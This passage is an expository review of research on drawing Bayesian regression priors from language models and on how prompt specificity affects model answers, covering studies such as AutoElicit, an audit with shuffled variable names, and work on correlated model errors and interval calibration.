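where each weight wⱼ is the change in y when xⱼ rises by one and the other variables stay the same. For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression uses the same weighted sum to predict the logarithm of the odds.

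Ordinary regression estimates the weights from the data alone. Bayesian regression starts from a prior, a probability distribution that states which weights are plausible before any data are seen, and combines it with the data:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

The result, called the posterior, is a compromise between the prior and the evidence from the data. If both follow a normal distribution, the posterior mean is an average of their means, weighted by one divided by each distribution's variance.

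Suppose the true weight is 2 and a few observations give an estimate of 1.6, with a standard error of 0.5. The precision of this estimate is 1/0.5² = 4. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Weight of the prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.54 |

The prior in the first row is often called uninformative, because it favors neither direction of effect and the data soon outweigh it. A good prior, as in the second row, brings the estimate closer to the truth than the data could alone. The third prior has the wrong mean and a very small spread, so it would take 25 times as much data to match the prior's weight. A useful prior therefore needs a sensible spread as well as a sensible mean.

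Statisticians can obtain priors by interviewing experts, but this is slow and the experts need some training in probability. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, asked language models instead. They wrote one description of the model's role and one of the task, and had a language model reword each of them ten times. Every combination of a role and a task makes a prompt, which gives 100 prompts. In reply to each one, the model guesses a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for the weight of every variable. The prior for a weight is the mixture

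p(w) = Σₖ πₖ · N(w | μₖ, σₖ²)

where N is the normal distribution and the shares πₖ are random and add up to one.

The mixture measures uncertainty by how much the model's guesses vary with the wording. The prior is narrow if all 100 wordings lead to similar guesses, and wide or with several peaks if they don't. In a breast cancer dataset, GPT-3.5's prior for the texture of the cell nuclei had two separate peaks, perhaps reflecting uncertainty about whether the effect was positive or negative. Using 49 wordings instead of 100 noticeably changed the shape of the priors but made little difference to the predictions. These results don't establish whether a model's stated spread is a reliable guide to its errors.

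### A task the model could not know

Capstick and colleagues invented a task, y = 2a − b + c, to see what a description contributes. They called the variables "feature 0", "feature 1" and "feature 2", so the names carried no information, and gave GPT-3.5 five descriptions of increasing detail. The first stated only that the outcome was linear in the variables. Each of the next three added a sentence about one more variable, for instance that when feature 0 rises by 1, the outcome rises by 2. The fifth gave the equation.

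Each new sentence moved the prior for its variable towards the true weight. The first reduced the error of the resulting regression by a factor of about 100, and each later one helped less than the one before. The equation gave a better prior than the three sentences, although they contain the same information. So the form of the facts mattered even when the model could get them only from the prompt.

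With the prior drawn from the vaguest description, the regression did worse than with the uninformative prior. Told only that the relationship was linear, GPT-3.5 gave means of about 0.50, −0.32 and 0.56 with standard deviations of about 0.12, 0.08 and 0.14, although it could have given means of 0 and wide spreads. The true value of the first weight is 2, more than twelve standard deviations from the guess. This is the overconfident prior in the third row of the table above. All three guesses had the correct sign, although nothing in the description indicated the signs.

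With the full equation and only five observations, the priors reduced the error to about a tenth of what the uninformative prior gave. The advantage was gone after 20 observations, because the task was easy enough to learn from the data. GPT-3.5 was much worse at using the equation when the researchers gave it values of the three variables and asked for the outcome directly. Its answers were often wrong, and it seemed to avoid predicting negative numbers.

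### Urinary infections and the value of added facts

The most practical test came from a study of dementia care in England that aimed to detect urinary tract infections. Sensors in people's homes and mats in their beds recorded ten measures of activity and physiology, and staff confirmed infections by analysing urine samples. The dataset covered 78 people and 371 labelled days, 101 of them with an infection. It was private, so no model could have seen it in training.

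Priors from all three models in the main experiment (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of DeepSeek's R1) gave more accurate predictions than the uninformative prior, however many labels the regression had. With about 15 labels, the regression using a model's prior was as accurate as it ever became with the uninformative prior. Capstick and colleagues equate this to about 220 fewer days of data collection, but that figure is a projection. The study introduced some devices partway through, and the regression did not learn from the earliest labels. Accuracy is also a limited measure for these data, since a rule that always predicts "no infection" would be right on 73% of days.

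The researchers then added three facts from an expert to the description: people who have had more infections are more likely to have another, and people with an infection wake more at night and use the bathroom more. GPT-3.5's priors for these variables had already leaned in the right direction. They shifted further upwards with the added facts, but the predictions improved only slightly.

This fits the results of both studies. One sentence cut the error a hundredfold for the invented equation because the model had no other way to know the weight. For the urinary infections, three sentences did little because the variable names had already drawn out most of the same knowledge. The descriptions in *LLM-Select* likewise mostly gave background to a task that the names had already made clear. The comparison is inexact because *LLM-Select* needed only an ordering of the variables, while a prior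 also depends on the size and direction of each effect. A description could improve the model's guesses about size and direction without changing the order.

Informative names did not guarantee a good prior. On a public heart disease dataset, GPT-3.5 often gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is the uninformative prior, so it gained nothing. GPT-4 and DeepSeek did considerably better on that dataset, but DeepSeek's prior for a diabetes dataset was worse than the uninformative one. GPT-4's prior for thyroid disease helped when data were scarce, but it was too narrow for additional data to override. Priors from two small Llama models were worse than the uninformative one for both heart disease and urinary infections.

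### Stated beliefs and direct predictions

A language model can also make the predictions itself, an approach called in-context prediction. The prompt contains the task description, a new case to predict and perhaps some solved cases. If the model uses the same knowledge here as when it is prompted for a prior, its predictions should reflect that prior.

To check, Capstick and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to behave like a linear model and had it predict outcomes for 25 random inputs, five times for each of the 100 descriptions. They then fitted a regression to each set of answers to estimate the weights the model was in effect using. Most of these weights were close to zero, while the priors the model had stated for the same variables were usually clearly positive or negative. The researchers suspect that the model had the knowledge but didn't use it when predicting. If so, asking for the weights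 directly draws out more of that knowledge than asking for predictions, even with the same task description.

GPT-3.5 also had trouble combining its knowledge with data. Once the prompt included 25 solved cases, it kept to a linear rule on only two of the four public datasets, and the linear weights changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires on only one of those two. This agrees with the drifting predictions that Falck and colleagues found in models of the same period. When the language model supplies only the prior, ordinary software does the updating, which avoids this problem.

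Capstick and colleagues compared the stated priors with in-context prediction by calculating how probable the real data were under each method before it had seen any solved cases. Only the stated priors beat the uninformative prior on every dataset. Whether they also beat in-context prediction depended on the task, although the abstract says they consistently did. The researchers still recommend the priors, partly because a clinician can inspect them and partly because they are cheap. The full set for all six datasets cost $0.41 with GPT-3.5 and $7.56 with GPT-4.

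They also tested an earlier method by Gouk and Gao, in which a language model generates whole rows of data for the regression to learn from. This method did worse than the uninformative prior on the artificial dataset and the private one. It did surprisingly well in two cases on public datasets, but Capstick and colleagues suspect that the models were reproducing memorised rows. GPT-3.5 could reproduce the opening rows of the heart disease data exactly, but not rows chosen at random. Memorised rows should matter less when the model is prompted only for a prior.

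### Expert roles and missing descriptions

Both kinds of prompt often begin by telling the model what sort of specialist it is. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this changes the priors. The researchers asked several models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, questions similar to those in an earlier study, in which six psychologists had estimated the typical sizes of effects and correlations in their fields. The models answered as an expert, as a conference of experts or as a non-expert, and some of the prompts also mentioned a formal procedure for interviewing experts.

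Several models gave more weight to extreme values when they answered as experts rather than non-experts. The choice of subfield, such as social psychology or cognitive neuroscience, made no noticeable difference. The priors varied more between models than between prompts. Most models centred their priors on a small effect of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, whatever the role, while GPT-4 chose about 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the psychologists'. The true distribution of effects is unknown, so these results don't show which priors were more accurate.

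To check priors against facts, Selby and colleagues asked language models for priors on December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, then counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to predict better than the prior did. In many cases the prior was so far off that two observations were enough, the minimum for calculating a spread. The priors were slightly better for large cities, which presumably appear more often in the training data.

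Selby and colleagues also removed values from 64 public datasets and asked Llama 2 and Mistral models to fill them in. They gave each model an expert role based on the dataset's description and showed it the other values in the same row. Two standard methods that learn from the other rows did better. The researchers attribute some of the largest errors to poor documentation, as in a dataset on faults in steel plates, where the variable descriptions gave too little detail for a model to work out what the numbers meant.

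## Hidden names and shuffled descriptions

A prior drawn from a language model can help a regression for several reasons. The model may connect the variables with what it has learned about the field. It may have memorised results for the dataset itself, since the best-known datasets appear in hundreds of tutorials. Or its guesses may be small and cautious, which stabilises any regression with few data. Removing or rearranging words in the prompt can help distinguish these explanations. Zou and Liu (2026) did this in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* for priors like those of *AutoElicit*.

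### How the audit worked

Zou and Liu used one fixed prompt. In it, they addressed the model as an expert statistician that could not see the data, described the dataset and gave a line on each variable. They then asked for a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for every regression weight. The weights were for variables standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a weight of 0.5 means that when the variable rises by one standard deviation, the outcome rises by half of one.

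Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered the prompt three times for five of the six main datasets. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google, answered for all six. The results on New York house sales, shuffled descriptions, reworded prompts, formulas from physics and economics, and 18 outside problems come from Gemini alone, so they may not hold for stronger models.

Earlier studies mostly compared a language model's prior with an uninformative prior centred on zero. Zou and Liu added stronger baselines. Some also centre every weight on zero but set the spread from the data, using either one spread for all the weights or a separate one for each. Others are ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and the horseshoe, a prior suited to problems where only a few variables matter.

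The table gives the prediction error after training on 20 examples. The first four rows compare against the best classical method for each dataset. The last two rows, which have yes-or-no outcomes and use a different measure of error, compare against the uninformative prior. The New York row uses Gemini's prior, and the others use Claude's.

| Dataset | Best without a language model | Model's prior | Change in error |
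|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, artificial outcomes | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| New York house sales | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, real outcomes | 1.726 | 2.160 | +25.1% |
| Breast cancer | 0.279 | 0.247 | −11.5% |
| Random weights | 0.630 | 0.725 | +15.1% |

How much Claude's prior helps depends on what it is compared with. On the diabetes data, it cut the error by 13% compared with the uninformative prior, but by less than 1% compared with the best classical method, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. The results also depend on the error measure. The large loss on the real California data comes from a few extreme test cases, and when Zou and Liu left those out, Claude's prior did best. On the breast cancer data, Claude's prior lowered the error, while Gemini's raised it from 0.279 to 0.323.

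The last dataset is a stress test. Zou and Liu drew its true weights at random, so knowledge of the subject could not have helped, and a confident guess was bound to make the results worse.

### When a guess beats the data alone

Whether a prior helps depends on how wrong it is, how strong it is and how much the data can correct it. This is easiest to see when the variables are uncorrelated, because one can then treat each weight separately.

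Let d be the difference between the prior mean and the true weight, t² the variance of the prior and s² the variance of the noise in the outcome. With n examples, the data alone give an estimate with variance s²/n. Bayesian regression averages the two and gives the prior a share of

a = s² / (s² + n·t²)

The expected squared error of the result is then

a²·d² + (1 − a)²·s²/n

where the first term comes from the prior's error and the second from noise in the data. Without a prior, the expected squared error is s²/n. The prior therefore wins if

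a²·d² ≤ a(2 − a)·s²/n

Dividing by a and replacing it with its definition gives

n(d² − 2t²) ≤ s²

If d² is at most 2t², meaning the guess misses by no more than about 1.4 of its own standard deviations, the left side is never positive and the prior helps at every sample size. A worse guess helps only up to n = s²/(d² − 2t²).

Suppose s² = 1 and t² = 0.1. With d = 0.6, the prior helps for up to about six examples, since 1/(0.36 − 0.2) = 6.25. With d = 0.4, the prior always helps, because d² = 0.16 is less than 0.2. The table gives the expected squared errors.

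| Examples | Data alone | Prior with d = 0.4 | Prior with d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.112 | 0.231 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.086 | 0.164 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.149 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.0112 |

The worse prior does the most relative harm at around 22 examples, where it adds about 25% to the error. The harm then fades as further examples outweigh the prior. Even the better prior can do harm if the model is overconfident. If the model had stated a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the prior with d = 0.4 would do harm beyond 16 examples.

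This condition compares the model's prior with having no prior. The model's prior beats a zero-centred prior with the same spread exactly when its guess is closer to the true weight than zero is, whatever the sample size. This can be hard to achieve for variables with little effect. If the true weight is 0.1, a guess of 0.3 has the right sign but is further off than zero.

Nobody knows d in advance, so Zou and Liu also tried keeping the model's means but setting the spread from the data. In the stress test, this cut the added error from 0.095 to 0.023. A mixture of that prior and the uninformative one, weighted by how well each accounts for the data, cut it to 0.010. But on three datasets where the model's means helped, the model's own spread gave errors 0.5–2.5% lower than the spread set from the data.

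### Removing the names

In the simplest control, Zou and Liu replaced the variable names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, and the descriptions with a sentence that conveyed nothing. Claude then always returned the uninformative prior, which has a standard deviation of 1, for every weight. Gemini gave means at or near zero on all 28 problems in the audit, but with smaller standard deviations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

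So the useful part of Claude's priors came from the words, not from a habit of cautious guessing. The two effects are harder to separate for Gemini, because a narrow prior around zero can itself reduce the error. On the New York sales, Gemini's prior with names did 5.7% better than its prior without them, and that gap is the better measure of what the names contributed.

Zou and Liu then forbade Gemini to answer zero. Its guesses had the right sign 52% of the time, which is about chance. They followed a fixed pattern unrelated to the data. The first weight was positive in every answer, the second negative in 94% and the third positive in 95%. On the California and breast cancer data, where the first variable happens to be a strong positive influence, this pattern looked much like real knowledge. Such tests should therefore also change the order of the variables.

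Hiding the names cannot separate understanding from memory, because a model needs the names for both. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) had already compared several formats for this reason. One replaced the names with X1 to Xn and rescaled the numbers, and another kept the names but changed a few irrelevant digits.

### Descriptions on the wrong columns

In the next control, Zou and Liu gave the eight columns of the New York sales data neutral names and attached each description to the wrong column. They then checked whether Gemini's new guesses matched its original ones more closely by description or by column. The match by description was closer in all 20 rearrangements, which would happen by chance about one time in a million. The distance between the guessed and true weights rose from 0.45 to 1.09, and predictions with 20 examples became 10% worse than with the uninformative prior.

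With neutral names, the prompt contained little information besides the descriptions. Zou and Liu repeated the test on all 28 problems with the real column names, so each name was paired with another variable's description. On 17 problems the prior barely changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the new guesses and the old. On the New York sales, the distance from the true weights rose only from 0.455 to 0.497. In these cases, a name of a word or two outweighed a longer description that contradicted it.

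One exception was a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, whose columns are called X1 to X8. The guesses followed the shuffled descriptions, and in the worst case the prior made predictions 53% worse than the uninformative one. In another, a problem about particles settling in a fluid, the guesses never matched the descriptions better than the names. But the contradiction between the two evidently made the guesses less accurate, since their typical distance from the truth more than doubled, from 0.32 to 0.72.

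This helps explain why hand-written descriptions added so little in *LLM-Select*. The two tests differ slightly, though, because Zou and Liu show which text a model follows when the name and description conflict. A correct description next to a correct name could still make the size of a guess more accurate.

### Names on the wrong numbers

Since the audit's prompts contain no data, a model that can't see the names has almost nothing to work with. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran similar controls on models that saw solved examples and had to predict new cases. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 datasets from nine scientific fields. They scored the predictions using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse.

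With five examples, correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with the same numbers without names. The researchers then mismatched the names and numbers.

| Names in the prompt | Gain in R² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but with the values on a different scale | 0.234 |
| Shuffled among the variables | 0.046 |
| Taken from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Shuffled names still reveal the field and usually the task, but they helped little. This suggests that general context contributed little here and that the gain came from knowing what each number represented. The results for the outcome's name also support this, since it added 0.063 alone but only 0.009 once the other names were present. Telling the models to treat the names as informative added 0.014.

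Names were also a poor substitute for data. With names and no examples, the median R² was −0.335, worse than always predicting the average. The contribution of names shrank from 0.343 with five examples to 0.04 with 100, as one would expect of a prior. *TabLLM* (2022) reported the same tendency in a much older model, where shuffling the column names made a difference only with 16 or fewer training examples. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) used the same small Gemini model as the audit and 250 rows of data. Hiding the names raised its error by only 1.1 percentage points on average and lowered it on two of the eight datasets.

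Ma and colleagues also built 25 tasks from known formulas in which the examples could not show which of two inputs mattered more. One task was to predict how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. Depth and width were equal in every example, so only their names indicated which mattered more. Swapping the two names shifted predictions in the expected direction in 92% of comparisons and fully reversed the preference in 69%.

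They then replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names. On a scale from +1 (predictions follow the real formula) to −1 (they follow the formula with the inputs swapped), the models started at 0.89. When all five examples contradicted the names, the score fell only to −0.24, while the same examples without names brought it to −0.86. In four of the five models, the shift fitted Bayes' rule well. The fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave the names very little weight. These results support the Bayesian account more than Falck and colleagues' results with models from 2024 and earlier, although the tasks here are simpler, with only two inputs each.

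A higher score with correct names than with wrong ones does not prove that correct names help, because the wrong names may have lowered the score. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives an example from *TabLLM*'s results on credit data. The score with correct names was 0.09 higher than with altered names but 0.13 lower than with the bare values. The bare version also changed the layout of the prompt, so the names may not account for the whole 0.13 difference. Ma and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring every gain against a prompt without names.

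### Data that no model could have memorised

To rule out memorised rows, Zou and Liu collected 1,434 sales of small houses in New York City between 20 May and 30 June 2026. Google says Gemini's knowledge ends in January 2025. With 20 sales to learn from, Gemini's prior reduced the error by 5.8% compared with the best classical method. The advantage fell to 3.4% with 35 sales and 2.2% with 50, and it disappeared by 100.

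Gemini's prior improved price predictions only modestly. The regression that used it had an error of 1.011, while always predicting the average price would give an error of about 1. Most of the improvement was on unusual houses outside the range of the training examples, and the best classical method did equally well on the rest. The prior was more useful for estimating the regression weights, where it cut the error by 25%. The test does not entirely rule out memory, because although Gemini's training data cannot have included these sales, it no doubt included the general fact that larger houses cost more.

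Three further problems had weights that do not appear in any published source. Zou and Liu generated data from formulas for the pressure lost along a pipe, the speed at which a particle settles in a fluid and the cost of producing goods, and added some irrelevant variables. The prompt described the setting and the range of each variable but not the formula. Gemini gave every relevant variable the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero. Its guesses correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with the correct weights.

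The sizes of the weights were less exact. The prior's weights were between 46% and 65% as far from the weights in the data as a guess of zero for everything would have been. With 20 examples, the prior beat a strong classical method on two of the problems, by 5.4% and 7.2%, and tied on the third. With 50 examples it had no advantage. The formulas are in textbooks, so Gemini may well have recalled the laws. It would still have had to work out what each law implies for standardised variables over the stated ranges, and that is probably where the sizes went wrong.

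### Eighteen outside problems

Datasets that researchers choose may make their method look better than it is. Zou and Liu therefore wrote down a selection rule before retrieving any candidates from public collections, although they did not register it independently as planned. The rule selected 18 distinct problems. With 20 examples per problem, Gemini's prior beat the best classical method by 1.7% to 7.4% on six, including concrete strength, building energy efficiency and rental bike demand. On eight others, it ranged from 1.2% better to 3.7% worse. On the remaining four, it was clearly worse, by 8.8% to 57%.

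Two of those four datasets are artificial, one of them supposedly about pollen, and their descriptions have little to do with how the numbers were generated. Gemini's guesses for these two were further from the true weights than zero was, so they failed the test derived above. For a third dataset, on air quality, Gemini's guesses were much closer to the true weights than zero was, but two variables almost determine the outcome, which leaves very little noise. When the noise term s² is that small, a handful of examples already gives a better estimate than an inexact guess, so a confident prior soon makes the estimate worse.

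Zou and Liu had also set a rule that accepted the model's prior only if its guesses were closer than zero was to a first estimate from the data. The rule always rejected the prior in the two artificial cases but always accepted the air quality prior, with an error 17.5% above that of the best classical method. The mixture was safer, as it was never more than 7.5% worse than the best of the strategies compared, while the rule was up to 13.9% worse.

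### Why averaging answers does not help

A natural remedy for unreliable guesses is to ask many times and take the average. If each of K answers has an error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

v · [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Averaging 20 answers reduces the variance to 5% of v when ρ = 0, but only to 95% of v when ρ = 0.95, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between answers.

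In the audit, errors mostly correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from repeated prompts, reworded prompts, or the two companies' models. Zou and Liu calculated the correlations across the weights within each problem, so the formula is only a rough guide to their data, but the results matched its prediction. Averaging 20 Gemini answers instead of using one changed the distance from the true weights from 1.15 to 1.16 on the California data with artificial outcomes, and left it at 0.72 on the diabetes data.

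Averaging can make matters worse if the user treats the answers as independent evidence and becomes more confident. With 20 answers, this divides the standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5, even though the guess is no better than before. On the diabetes data, intervals that should have contained 90% of the true weights contained 76% with one answer and 10% with 20. The mixture in *AutoElicit* avoids this because it keeps the spread of the individual answers. Rewording the prompt 20 times, as *AutoElicit* does, still did not reliably improve the guesses. Their distance from the truth fell from 0.76 to 0.70 on the diabetes data but rose from 0.46 to 0.53 on the New York sales.

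Models also share errors on quite different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in three models' forecasts correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between people.

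### Effects taken one at a time

Much of the shared error in the audit seems to arise because the models gave the effect of each variable taken alone, whereas a regression weight measures a variable's effect with the others held constant.

In an invented example, floor area and number of bedrooms correlate at 0.8, and the true weights for house price are 0.6 for area and −0.1 for bedrooms, because dividing the same space into more rooms makes a house slightly less attractive. A regression on bedrooms alone would give −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38, since houses with more bedrooms are usually larger. A language model that answers 0.38 is right about how price varies with bedrooms alone, but has the wrong sign for a regression that also includes floor area.

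On the diabetes data, the two main models' guesses correlated at 0.93 and 0.97 with the weights from single-variable regressions, but only at 0.48 and 0.44 with those from the full regression. On the California data, the difference between the two kinds of weight accounted for up to 97% of the squared error. When Zou and Liu removed that component, the correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. The explanation is less certain for the diabetes data, where the estimate was unstable. It also cannot account for the stress test, where the models' errors stayed highly correlated after the same correction.

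More context did not fix the mistake. Zou and Liu gave Gemini the full table of correlations between the variables and told it to hold the others constant, but on the real California data its guesses still followed the single-variable effects almost as closely as before. Converting the guesses mathematically to correct for this made the predictions worse on every dataset tested. The models' single-variable knowledge still has some value, since effects estimated one variable at a time from the 20 training examples gave errors 7–13% higher than the models' guesses.

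### Stated confidence, model size and reasoning

The audit gives little reason to trust the spreads in models' answers. Claude's intervals, meant to contain 95% of the true weights, contained all of them on the diabetes data, while Gemini's contained only 10% on the breast cancer data. Part of this miscalibration could come from the confusion over single-variable effects. Two other studies avoid that confusion by having models estimate plain averages and percentages.

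*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for priors on 178 statistics from large datasets on health, jobs and company finance, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few of these figures are likely to appear in print. The priors were about as accurate as an estimate based on data from five randomly chosen people or companies. Combining a prior with real samples usually gave a better estimate than the samples alone. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy for health, but not reliably for jobs or finance.

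In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions of this kind, requesting an estimate and a 95% interval for each. One question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely conscientious. The intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table gives the median error, as a percentage of the true value, for five of the models.

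| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.8 | 82.7 | 77.8 |

Larger models were generally more accurate, and their intervals were better, though still poor. Claude Opus's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Haiku. More reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.2 but made no consistent difference across the models. Some comparisons are unreliable because models left questions unanswered. At low effort, DeepSeek's model used up its token budget and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions.

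By contrast, reasoning helped a lot with recalling facts and applying Bayes' rule, because the model could work towards a stored fact or calculate from numbers in the prompt. It could do neither when estimating a percentage that nobody has published. When uncertain, the models also tended to give low figures. On questions about American health, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

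Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen the intervals for other questions. Coverage then came close to 95% in most cases. They say the intervals needed to be two to five times as wide, but their formula applies the multiplier on each side of the estimate, so the new intervals are four to ten times as wide as the originals.

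In a smaller experiment, models could search the web before answering. Their estimates got worse overall. The typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%, while GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models analysed, seemed to improve. The experiment used at most 25 questions from each dataset, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

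## The same task described vaguely and in detail

Many prompts already make the task clear, so the remaining question is how much detail to add. Several studies have kept a task fixed and varied how specifically the prompt describes it. "Specific" means something different in each study, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Some use narrower words, while others add requirements, instructions or a whole description of the solution.

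Some added detail settles what the question is, while other detail only narrows the wording. "How long is the flight?" has no definite answer until the prompt includes a route, such as "from Oslo to Rome." The label "biology" similarly settles which kind of cell a question is about. Changing "flight" to "scheduled passenger service" narrows the wording but leaves the route open.

### How precise the answer should be

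A prompt also influences how precise the answer is. A model can correctly complete "Toronto is located in" with either "Ontario" or "Canada". In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) built about 20,600 test items like this from chains of facts, such as Toronto–Ontario–Canada, in the public database Wikidata. Each item had two true answers, one more precise than the other. They tested which answer was given a higher probability by five small models of the time, GPT-2 and two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa.

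On average, the models favoured the more precise answer in 57–63% of cases (50% would mean no tendency). For locations, the figure was only 42–50%. When the researchers hid the name of the place, the models favoured the broader location in at least 77% of pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the probability of a broad answer includes the probabilities of many narrower ones.

Examples in the prompt could change how precise a model's answer was. If the prompt first places Melbourne in Australia and Guangzhou in China, the pattern suggests "Canada" for Toronto. If it places them in Victoria and Guangdong, the pattern suggests "Ontario". Ten examples with precise answers raised GPT-2's preference for precise birthplaces from 59.7% to 81.0%. For BERT and RoBERTa, which use the text on both sides of a gap, it usually worked better to add a clause such as "which is located in" and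 a second gap for the broader answer. This raised the larger RoBERTa model's preference for precise birthplaces from 42.2% to 89.0%, although the clause contained no information about the person. A model that answers "Canada" may therefore also store "Ontario", in which case a test that accepts only "Ontario" would underestimate what it has stored.

A model's answer can still be too general when the prompt states a condition only once. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Specificity*, asked GPT-4 how a software development team could brainstorm effectively. It gave advice that would suit almost any office, such as setting an agenda, finding a comfortable room and encouraging everyone to take part. The researchers then had GPT-4 answer the general question and revise its answer once for each condition. The revised advice included pair programming and code reviews.

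On 1,000 requests with an average of 2.3 conditions each, this method raised the average rating from 4.47 to 4.80 out of 5. On a simpler set with one condition per request, it scored 4.84, about the same as asking directly (4.86). GPT-4 both wrote and rated the answers. A code review is also an odd way to brainstorm, so the more specific advice was not necessarily more useful.

Adding conditions can also make a task harder. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), a method for finding models' weaknesses, assumes that average scores fall as prompts become more specific. It is easier to write a poem about a cat than to write one in fourteen lines without using the letter "e". The added conditions change the task, so a lower score would not show that the extra detail confused the model.

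### Narrower words for the same question

Replacing individual words should, in principle, change a question's wording but not the task. For the master's thesis *Prompt Engineering* at the University of Göttingen, Schreiter (2024) replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with broader or narrower ones in test questions on science, mathematics, medicine and law. The four models tested were Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2, and the smaller Granite 13B and Flan-T5-XL. Too few questions had enough replaceable adjectives, so the results cover only nouns and verbs.

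The replacements came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The score of a word is

S = d − log((1 + n) / N) − log(l)

where d is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy, n the number of narrower terms below the word, N the total number of terms and l the number of senses the word has. The thesis prints a plus sign before the first logarithm, but this seems to be a mistake. It would reward words for having many narrower terms below them, and it could hardly produce the reported average of 21.4 for nouns.

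With N = 82,000, an invented noun that is nine steps down, with nothing below it and a single sense, scores 9 + 11.3 − 0 = 20.3. Another invented noun, six steps down with 200 narrower terms below it and four senses, scores 6 + 6.0 − 1.4 = 10.6. A prompt's specificity is the average score of its nouns or of its verbs. In one example from the thesis, changing "dog" to "poodle" raised the average from 19.36 to 20.60.

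For each replaceable word, Schreiter's software chose a broad, an intermediate and a narrow alternative. It then replaced a third, two-thirds or all of them. In one legal question, a breeder sells a mixed-breed puppy as a registered basset hound, and the model has to identify the legal theory that would best support the buyer's claim for a refund. The table shows the replacements for some of the question's nouns.

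| Original | Broad | Middling | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| purchaser | client | emptor | customer agent |
| representation | psychosexuality | version | appearance |
| contract | grant | charter | adhesion contract |
| theory | explanation | atomistic theory | atomism |
| case | instance | bit | humiliation |

The new words change the meaning. The case depends on a false representation, which all three versions omit. "Legal atomism" makes no sense here, and "adhesion contract" adds a fact to the case, because it is a legal term for a contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse.

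Some of these errors arose because the software chose the wrong sense of a word. In a small check, it chose the right sense 79% of the time. If errors are independent, it would get five words in a row right only 31% of the time. Even a correct replacement changes the content, since a question about poodles is narrower than a question about all dogs.

Schreiter correlated specificity with accuracy for all 24 combinations of model, question set and word type. Nineteen correlations were not statistically significant. The other five were negative, and four of them involved verbs. On multi-step school mathematics problems, more specific verbs were associated with lower accuracy in three of the four models, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.89. The single significant result for nouns could easily be due to chance.

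Broader words also lowered accuracy, and Mistral Large 2's largest drop, 0.154, came from replacing every replaceable noun with a broader one. Much of the loss from both broader and narrower words may therefore come from changes in meaning, which the experiment can't separate from the effect of narrower wording.

The thesis also reports a middle range of specificity in which all four models did best, but this result is based on the number of correct answers, not the percentage. If a model answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly at a specificity score near 18, and 80% of 100 questions correctly at a score near 22, the counts are 600 and 80, so the peak is at 18 even though the model did better at 22. The peak in the thesis also moved with the wording. For Granite, it was at 17.7 when all the replaceable nouns were broad and at 22.0 when they were narrow, as would be expected if the peak only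 marks where most of the questions are.

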